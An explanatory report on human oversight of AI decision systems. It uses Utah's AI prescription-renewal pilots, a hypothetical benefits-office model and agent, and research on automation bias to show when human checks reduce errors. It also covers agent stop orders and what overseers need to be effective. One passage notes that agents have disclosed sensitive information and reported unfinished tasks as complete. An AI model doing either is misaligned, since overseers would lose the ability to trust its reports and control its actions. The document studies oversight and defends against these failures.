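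Another Utah pilot sets explicit targets for a system from the company Legion, which renews existing prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, including some antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests beforehand, and agreement with the system has to exceed 98%. A physician reviews the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement has to exceed 99%. Legion moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both targets.

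These targets allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If the true rate of disagreement were 3%, the system would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second. The second stage is therefore the more demanding test, but in that stage physicians review prescriptions only after they have gone to the pharmacy.

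The system can also be wrong even when a physician agrees with it. A physician who sees the system's answer first may go along with it, and this automation bias would raise the agreement rate. The state could deal with this by having physicians decide some randomly chosen cases before they see the system's recommendation.

A good average can also hide failures in rare cases. If one patient in 50 has a condition that rules out a treatment, only about two people with it will be among the first 100 patients. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human review. A third pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of nearly 200 common medicines. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug,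 and about 10% at random after that. Counting each class separately is sensible, because good results with asthma drugs are weak evidence that the system handles blood-pressure drugs well.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April 2026 with concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that complex or conflicting cases must go to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can ask for human review. The campaign group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that several pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

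Public Citizen is right that sampling leaves most patients without a physician's check. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain a mistake in fewer than one week in five. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be hard to defend for drugs that can cause severe harm or whose harm takes months to appear. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that incidents in the Doctronic pilot ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the incidents that someone noticed.

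A staged design also needs a way to return to closer oversight. Physicians should resume approving every prescription if a weekly sample turns up several mistakes. They should do the same if the company makes a major change to its model, because the earlier results would be for a different system. Legion has to send the state monthly figures on agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients, and these could provide evidence for returning to full approval.

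The benefits office could use similar stages for its awards. If it wrongly refuses a claim, however, the claimant's rent may fall due before a later review finds the mistake. The office would therefore have reason to keep requiring a caseworker to approve refusals, even after a long run of good results.

### Agents that take thousands of actions

It isn't practical for a person to approve everything an AI agent does, because an agent takes many actions of its own to complete a task. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an agent that asks claimants for documents, checks tax records, updates files and schedules payments. At 30 actions per claim, it would take 300,000 actions a month. Reviewing each action for only ten seconds, which is too short to judge much, would take a caseworker more than 800 hours.

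A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that only shows across many of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour and declines some meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Over a week, however, it disproportionately declines meetings with students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would never have chosen this result, but could not detect it from any single decision.

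Their solution is *anticipatory oversight*, in which people set the terms before the agent starts, inspect what it did and then revise the terms. Managers already delegate to employees in much this way. But a manager can ask an employee whether they understand why something matters, and employees pick up a good deal from colleagues without anyone spelling it out. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an agent, so the person in charge has to state the reasons explicitly. They call the resulting document a normative agenda. For the benefits office, it might contain:

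- **Purposes.** The agent should decide claims within two weeks, but should take longer if it needs to in order to get a decision right.
- **Boundaries.** It may read tax records and ask claimants for documents. It may not contact a claimant's employer.
- **Considerations for cases that no rule covers.** One might be that claimants should not suffer because the office has lost their paperwork.
- **Triggers for involving a person.** A caseworker must approve any action that would refuse, reduce or stop a payment. The agent must also hand over a claim when it is uncertain or when the claim is unlike any it has handled before.

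The triggers require approval only for actions with serious consequences. If they applied to 1,000 refusals and 500 other actions a month, caseworkers would have 1,500 actions to approve instead of 300,000, so they would have time to read the files.

Because writing a limit down doesn't enforce it, Baum and colleagues distinguish an agent's own tendency to follow the agenda from barriers that hold regardless of that tendency. The office could block the agent's account from issuing refusals, so that a refusal would need a caseworker's login even if the agent misread its instructions. Agents have sometimes disclosed sensitive information or reported unfinished tasks as complete, so the office also needs activity logs that don't depend on the agent's own reports.

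Staff then have to read those logs for patterns. Suppose the agent keeps asking self-employed claimants for more documents. Each request looks reasonable, but many claimants give up after the fourth. The agent hasn't refused anyone, so no trigger has sent their claims to a caseworker. Someone who followed claims from application to payment could see that these people weren't getting their money. The office could then limit the agent to two requests before a caseworker has to take over, and check the following week that the agent was keeping to the limit.

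Baum and colleagues set three conditions for this kind of oversight. The agenda has to express reasons and how they can outweigh one another, not just list prohibitions. People have to be able to compare the agent's record with those reasons, which they could not do if they had a million explanations to read. Revisions have to take effect reliably and soon enough to matter for the next inspection.

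Baum and colleagues' position is philosophical, and they have not shown in a trial that it protects anyone. They admit that an agenda and a timetable of inspections can turn into paperwork that changes nothing. They also limit their account of responsibility to one person supervising one or more agents. In a benefits office, ministers, managers and the software firm all influence the terms, so the office would have to decide who writes the agenda and who answers for it.

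Baum and colleagues hold that whoever is in charge of an agent owes an explanation to the people it harms, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm, because the person in charge had the chance to take precautions. This is a demanding standard, and a good one for a public office. But an explanation doesn't cover anyone's financial losses, and Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question.

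### A stop with a time limit

People also need a way to halt an agent when the limits fail. If the benefits office requires its agent to stop within 30 seconds of a halt order, staff can time whether it does. They have no measurable standard to test if a deployer promises only to be able to "intervene".

The 30 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If the agent worked eight hours a day, it would take about 1,875 actions an hour, so it could take up to 16 more after the order before it stopped. If staff took four hours to notice a fault, the agent would take 7,500 actions before anyone gave the order. The office would therefore gain more from noticing faults sooner than from stopping the agent a few seconds faster, and it should set time limits for both noticing a fault and stopping the agent.

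Halting the agent doesn't recall the letters it has sent or restore the payments it has cancelled. The office would need a list of everything the agent had done since the fault began, a way to reverse those actions, and caseworkers ready to take over the unfinished claims.

### When to keep the system out of the decision

For some decisions, none of these arrangements gives people enough protection. Suppose a benefits office has a model that predicts which claimants will commit fraud in the coming year and recommends stopping their payments now. A caseworker can't check a prediction about next year, whether they have to approve each recommendation or only monitor the system and intervene when needed. A review 12 months later could show that the model was wrong, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. The office should not use this model to stop payments.

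Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may be impossible in some settings, and note that scholars have questioned whether it is ethically defensible at all for lethal autonomous weapons. Baum and colleagues conclude that if existing technology can't meet their three conditions, organisations should put off using high-risk agents rather than lower the standard. They leave open whether using one anyway would break the AI Act.

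Sometimes the office can make a decision safe enough to oversee by changing its consequences. If it kept paying the claimants the model flagged while investigators looked for evidence, a false prediction would harm them much less. The investigators would also have something to check, because they would be looking for past fraud rather than trying to predict it.

A staff shortage needs a similar answer. An office with 60 hours a month for reading can properly read 180 of its 1,000 recommended refusals. If it can't hire anyone, it could pay the other 820 claimants until somebody has read their files. About 740 of them would receive money they don't qualify for. But the office would bear the cost of having too few caseworkers, and the 80 or so who do qualify could still pay their rent.

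## Working out whether a human check will reduce errors

A caseworker who carefully reads every file can still increase the number of wrong decisions, because some overrides replace a model's correct decision with a mistaken one. An office can estimate in advance whether a check will help if it knows how often the model is wrong, how often caseworkers catch its mistakes, and how often they overturn its correct decisions.

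### Counting the errors

Two rates describe the caseworker. The *hit rate* is the share of the model's wrong refusals that the caseworker overrides. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of its correct refusals that the caseworker overrides by mistake. Suppose the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%:

1. The model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are correct.
2. The caseworker overrides half of the 100 wrong refusals, which leaves 50.
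3. The caseworker also overrides 5% of the 900 correct refusals, so 45 people who don't qualify receive money.
4. The office now makes 50 + 45 = 95 errors, compared with 100 if nobody had checked.

The office has spent about 333 hours reading to reduce its errors by five. Although the false-alarm rate looks low, it applies to nine times as many cases as the hit rate.

Now suppose the software firm improves the model so that only 10 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. The same caseworker corrects 5 of them but overturns about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to about 55.

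| Wrong refusals in 1,000 | Corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 91 | about 45 | about 45 | about 91 |
| 10 | 5 | about 50 | about 55 |

This caseworker corrects as many errors as they introduce when about 91 in 1,000 refusals are wrong. In general, this break-even share is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the rate of catching wrong refusals, here 5 ÷ (5 + 50).

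People who judge machines by their accuracy are surprised by how many alerts can be false when a condition is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describes approved software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. It finds 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients who have none. But in a hospital where only 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of the software's alerts are false.

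### What a wrong refusal should count for

The table treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Once the office attaches a cost to each kind of error, the check reduces harm when:

*hit rate × share wrong × cost of a wrong refusal > false-alarm rate × share right × cost of a wrong payment*

The left side is the average harm the caseworker prevents per file, and the right side is the average harm the caseworker adds. With the original model, the left side is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times the harm of a wrong refusal, and the right side is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 times the harm of a wrong payment, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is at least nine-tenths as bad as a wrong payment. With the better model, the figures are 0.005 and 0.0495, so a wrong refusal would have to be about ten times as bad as a wrong payment.

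The principle that people's rights rank above those of AI systems does not settle whether a human check will reduce errors. That requires a judgment about people, because the model loses nothing from either kind of error. Wrongly refusing a claim hurts the claimant, while wrongly paying one costs taxpayers, and perhaps other claimants if the budget is fixed.

Suppose a month's benefit is €800. With the better model, the check gets five people the money they qualify for but also results in about €40,000 going to people who don't qualify, or €8,000 for each eligible person it helps. Some may find this acceptable because a person without savings can lose their home over €800, a risk the state doesn't face. But a wrong payment can also harm the person who receives it, because the office may demand the money back after they have spent it. How much weight a wrongful refusal deserves also depends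 on how quickly the claimant can get it reversed.

Claimants as a group lose little from a check on refusals, since every override turns a refusal into a payment. A check on awards can hurt them, because its overrides take payments away. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 claims that the model would pay should have been refused, and the same caseworker reviews them all. The caseworker stops 45 wrong payments but also refuses about 445 people who qualify. This check would be justified only if a wrong payment were about ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, which few people would argue. An office that extends checking from refusals to all claims as a precaution could therefore do a great deal of harm.

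Ministers or senior managers should choose the weight openly. Otherwise, each caseworker will choose one without noticing when they decide how suspicious a refusal has to look before they overturn it.

### Telling errors apart and being ready to act

A caseworker with a low hit rate may be unable to tell wrong refusals from right ones, or may be able to tell them apart but reluctant to override the wrong ones. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan, separates *sensitivity* (how well someone distinguishes errors from correct outputs) from *response bias* (how readily they call something an error). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and argues that effective oversight consists of reliably detecting errors and then intervening effectively.

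A change in bias moves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction. If a manager tells caseworkers to override more often, they will catch more wrong refusals but also overturn more correct ones. To catch more wrong refusals without overturning more correct ones, caseworkers need greater sensitivity, which comes from better information or skill.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, calculates the best threshold for overriding an output by multiplying the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by the ratio of what is at stake in each. If 900 refusals are correct, 100 are wrong and the stakes are equal, the caseworker should override a refusal only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear when a refusal is wrong as when it is correct. With the better model, the threshold rises to 99 times.

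If the strength of evidence follows a bell curve, as the theory usually assumes, and the two errors are equally bad, the caseworker in the example overrides too readily. With the stricter threshold for overriding the original model, the same person would correct about 30 wrong refusals and overturn about 14 correct ones, leaving 84 errors instead of 95. But 20 more people would wrongly go without money. If a wrong refusal counts five times as much as a wrong payment, the stricter threshold is worse.

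### Automation bias among doctors

The 50% hit rate is invented. The most thorough measurements of how people respond to wrong advice come from medicine, where researchers often find automation bias.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, then lowered its accuracy in stages to 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last stage, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different sound, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

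While the system was 90% accurate, the doctors using it were right about 81% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy by about nine points, as in the invented example of the caseworker and the better model. As the system failed, the doctors were more accurate than it was, but less accurate than doctors who had not yet seen its advice. In the last stage, the system was always wrong and the doctors were right 58% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have given the system's answer for about 42% of the recordings.

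Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, one in eight mentioned it, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation. Many people recommend this as a defence against automation bias, but it didn't help here. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but in the last stage only 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% in the group that saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors came to doubt themselves more than the machine, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Other studies have found some benefit from deciding first, so this result counts against relying on the method but doesn't refute it.

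In a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

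The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's cases contained no planted error. If the harm was confined to the other half, it averaged about 28 points per case. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on-screen cues about accuracy raised the scores of doctors facing similar errors by 7.6 points, so the bias can be reduced.

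Experience gives human reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI system were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

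A wrong recommendation can also make someone miss what they would have seen unaided. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 reviews with AI assistance and missed a diagnosis 35 times. The model had also made a mistake in 19 of these. The shared mistakes came from six cases, and pathologists had correctly identified the cancer in four of those when working without the AI. The model's confidence scores were low for all six, which suggests an office could find some of its riskiest outputs in advance.

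Doctors may cope better with a false alert than with a missing one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which radiologists handled incorrect cancer alerts well, and warns that a wrongly "clean" AI reading may be more dangerous because it can suppress their usual search. A false alert at least shows the radiologist where to look. In the benefits office, the errors that raise no alert would be among the 9,000 claims that the model passes for payment. If it awards someone too little, nothing prompts a caseworker to open the file.

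### Why people miss rare errors

The calculation for the better model assumed that the caseworker would still catch half the mistakes. That is probably optimistic, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it affects trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners as well as students in laboratories, and how drivers are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are uncommon.

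Becker and colleagues describe three possible mechanisms:

- **Stopping sooner.** People who seldom find anything learn to give up earlier. A caseworker who has read 99 correct refusals may skim the hundredth.
- **Needing more proof.** They become less willing to call something an error even when they are looking straight at it. A missing payslip that would once have prompted a phone call now looks like an ordinary gap in the file.
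- **Looking in the wrong places.** Their attention is less drawn to the features that mark a target, because they have not seen one recently.

In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added displays with known targets and gave feedback on them. They also took longer to answer that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which fits the first mechanism. In a later experiment with eye tracking, however, the added displays did not change how many items people inspected. They seemed to work by directing attention towards the target's features, so the added targets have to resemble the real ones.

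Reading a benefits file differs from searching a picture, but a good model makes few errors in either task. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around letters to mark them as targets. When the model was more accurate, participants did better overall, mainly because there were more correct boxes to accept. But they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside.

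If the caseworker's hit rate fell from 50% to 30% as errors became rare, the caseworker would catch three of the better model's ten mistakes while still overturning about 50 correct refusals. For the check to do more good than harm, a wrong refusal would then have to count more than 16 times as much as a wrong payment. The false-alarm rate might fall too, since someone who barely reads the files seldom overturns anything. With a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the caseworker would correct one wrong refusal and wrongly pay five people. Such a check does little harm, but the office pays for it every month and nine of the ten wrongly refused claimants still lose their money.

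Small errors are also harder to notice than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when a rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Similarly, a caseworker would be more likely to notice that the model had refused someone with no income than that it had wrongly put someone's income just above the limit, though both claimants would go without the money.

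### Whether overseers correct discrimination

Legislators want overseers to catch unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is often harder to detect, because it may show only when many claims are compared. People also disagree about what is fair, so there may be no agreed answer to use in measuring how often anyone spots unfairness.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers in Italy and Germany in 2023. First, 528 members of the public did sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other facts, and a "fair" version left both out. Finally,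 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's.

The researchers warned one group of professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. People working without a model favoured women and Germans. Those using the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women instead. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias in favour of Germans.

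The professionals often overrode the models, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following either model throughout would have earned most of them more money. Their overrides did not remove the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the results, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

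Someone who rejects fair and unfair recommendations equally often has a hit rate equal to their false-alarm rate. If both were 45% in the benefits office, the caseworker would approve 45 of the 100 wrongly refused people but also pay 405 people who don't qualify, so errors would rise from 100 to 460. The experiment shows that a high number of overrides is no evidence that overseers are correcting bias. It does not establish that caseworkers would do as badly as in this example, because it compared two models and did not test whether people could sort individual fair outputs from unfair ones.

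The Centre also interviewed 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their employer, were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem. They had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated models that preferred candidates of certain races, and concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency.

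### People and machines together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could compare measures as different as diagnostic accuracy and essay quality. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large difference, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

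Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect better technology to solve the problem.

Newer evidence does not support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

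The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It is also a demanding standard, because it uses the higher of two slightly noisy scores from each experiment, one for the person and one for the machine, and the higher score tends to be partly luck. The results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts what will happen in any single workplace. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

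The two averages apply to different decisions at the benefits office. If caseworkers now decide alone, giving them a model would probably reduce their errors. If the model would otherwise decide alone and is more accurate than the caseworkers, adding them as a check would probably increase errors. A manager can therefore cite the same research to justify both introducing the model and removing the caseworkers. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists the belief that people and machines work better together among several flawed assumptions about oversight.

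The 2024 review may be the closer guide for an office whose model only scores claims, since the 2026 review left out simple predictive models. In both reviews, the AI's advantage over people was clearest, or the losses from combining the two were greatest, in tasks that involve deciding between options, as a benefits decision does.

### When people add accuracy

A person is most useful when they have information that the AI system lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. Each worked with the image alone or with the addition of an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI system had not been trained on clinical histories, which privacy rules make hard to obtain for training. The researchers compared the readings with the combined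 opinion of five senior specialists.

Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the AI both mistake the same shadow for pneumonia, the radiologist becomes more confident in the error because the AI agrees. A caseworker makes the same mistake by treating the model's risk score as confirmation of a suspicion that came from the same bank statement.

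Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. Radiologists should rarely decide with the AI's help unless they can learn to use it better.

In the benefits office, a caseworker might know that the €12,000 in a claimant's account is compensation for an injury, which the rules disregard, while the model's data show only savings above the limit. Knowing such facts raises the hit rate without making the caseworker overturn more correct refusals. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a caseworker would cut the original model's 100 errors to 29. With the better model, the same caseworker would correct 8 of 10 errors and add about 10 wrong payments. Total errors would still rise from 10 to 12, but the check would reduce harm as long as a wrong refusal counted at least a quarter more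 than a wrong payment.

People also add accuracy when they are better at the task than the AI. In the 2024 review, people and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when the people were the more accurate of the two. People therefore have good reason to check a weak model, but less reason to check a strong one when they have no extra information.

Dividing the work can help too. In the 2026 review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies the idea to American food aid in a simulation. An AI system flags likely payment errors, reviewers handle the flagged cases, and some of the unflagged cases go through ordinary review. Even when the AI caught every error it was capable of detecting, 21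 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-led review alone, while 27 reached it when ordinary review was added. Ordinary review helps because people can find errors in the unflagged cases that the AI can't detect.

In the simulation, the combined approach did worse when reviewers failed to correct a flagged error than when the AI missed one, because flagged cases were not checked again. These results depend on assumptions, such as that 80% of flags point to real errors, and do not measure how well actual reviewers perform.

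An office might also send people only the cases in which the model is unsure. This is sensible, but showing them the model's answer can undo the benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers helped them when it was right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 questions it got wrong. On those questions, where the researchers needed an independent view, participants adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

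### From the laboratory to the office

The benefits office can't learn its own hit rate from any of these experiments. Researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or had experts decide the correct answers, but the office doesn't know which of its 1,000 refusals are wrong. It would have to measure its caseworkers' rates itself.

Errors are also far more common in most experiments than in a system anyone would choose to use. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and in the trial in Pakistan, half the cases contained planted errors. People may be more alert in such a study than at work, where the low-prevalence effect would make them miss more errors. But a participant has only an hour or so to get to know a system, while a caseworker who has used one for two years may have learned where it fails.

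*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people became much worse at matching faces when the AI was wrong, but acknowledges that participants may have agreed with it too easily because their mistakes in the laboratory had no real consequences. A caseworker who knows that a family will lose its income may check more carefully. But a caseworker also has a queue of cases and a manager, and may fear being blamed for overriding a refusal that turns out to be right.

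Many experiments also withhold the information that makes people useful. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, doctors heard a recording but could not examine the patient or see other test results. Someone who can telephone a claimant may do much better than someone who reads an invented case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast cancer decisions by giving 20 trainee doctors written descriptions of scans. Its authors warn against applying the results to doctors who read real images.

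In a trial of about 55,000 women at a working clinic in Stockholm, an AI system read each mammogram alongside two radiologists. Iversen (2025) reports in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* that the radiologists were significantly less likely to call a woman back for more tests if only the AI had flagged her scan, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. They seem to have trusted the AI too little, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did, whereas most of the laboratory studies found the opposite.

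The clinic's radiologists were deciding whether to act on an extra warning, so their default was to ignore the AI. The benefits office's caseworkers would be deciding whether to reject a recommendation already on the screen, so their default would be to follow it. The caseworkers are therefore more likely to err by accepting too many recommendations. But if the office assumes this and simply tells them to override more often, it could end up with the 45 wrong payments while helping few extra people.

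## Giving the overseer knowledge, time and authority

Telling caseworkers to override more often makes them more suspicious, but no better at recognising a wrong refusal. For that, the office has to change what they know and how they work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

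- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to see the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer is alert and free enough to decide on that action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

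All four conditions can be met to different degrees. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking recommendations about university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by reasoning about what reducing a risk requires, not from experiments, and they do not say how much of each is enough.

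Managers often assume that the four conditions are met. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common false assumptions about overseers, several of which closely match these conditions.

| Condition | False assumption | What to provide | Main cost | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers have the authority and tools to override | Overrides that need no permission, and a way to get the system stopped | Some mistaken overrides | Caseworkers ask before disagreeing |
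| Epistemic access | Overseers know what to do, and explanations help them | Domain skill, training on known failures, the case file | Training time and better records | Caseworkers can give no reason for a refusal except the score |
| Self-control | Overseers are able to do the task | Enough minutes per file, and varied work | Staff hours | Approvals take seconds or come in bursts |
| Fitting intentions | Overseers will try to protect the people affected | No volume targets and no penalty for disagreeing | Slower output | Overrides stop when a target is due |

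### Power to change the outcome

Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no real difference. In the benefits office, an override might change a field on the caseworker's screen while the payment system still rejects the claim. Staff can check for this by tracing a few overridden claims to the bank transfer.

Managers can also take away an overseer's power to override a system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

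Caseworkers should be able to overturn a model's refusal without asking anyone. If a manager had to approve every override but not every refusal, disagreeing with the model would take a conversation instead of a click, which would give busy caseworkers a reason to agree. Caseworkers will sometimes be wrong, but the office can limit the damage by having a colleague check a sample of their decisions afterwards.

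For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person judges the case. The two can work in turn, or separately without seeing each other's answers, so that neither influences the other. Reading all 1,000 files twice would double the hours, so the office might use a second reader only when a refusal would remove someone's entire income.

Power over single claims doesn't help much if the model itself is faulty. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group that had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A caseworker who notices that the model keeps refusing self-employed people needs to know whom to tell. The person they tell should be able to suspend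 the model the same day, and should have to give reasons for leaving it running.

### Knowledge of the case and the system

A caseworker needs to know the benefit rules and see the claim file as well as the score. The score can't show that the office lost a missing payslip. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers may need to understand a system's inputs, an ability the AI Act doesn't list for overseers. For example, a caseworker who knows that the model uses last year's income can see why it refuses people who have just lost their jobs.

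The EDPS recommends training that covers how the system works, examples of its failures, the steps and tools for overriding it, and which kind of error does more harm. The examples of failures may be the most useful part. General training on AI did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system fail during training became less prone to automation bias.

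The office could give each new reviewer 30 closed claims, including ten that the model had wrongly refused, and discuss with them the ones they missed. At 12 minutes a claim, this would take six hours per reviewer, plus the time needed to establish the right answers.

Without training, people may not know how to use a risk score. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have had access to a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The European Data Protection Supervisor says that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its results, and that some followed them uncritically.

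### Explanations, confidence scores and evidence

Explanations of AI outputs, which many software firms offer, can make wrong advice more convincing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with just the system's answer and its confidence. In another 2021 study, which the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

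The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, citing other research in which well-designed explanations made people more critical. The content of the explanation seems to matter a great deal.

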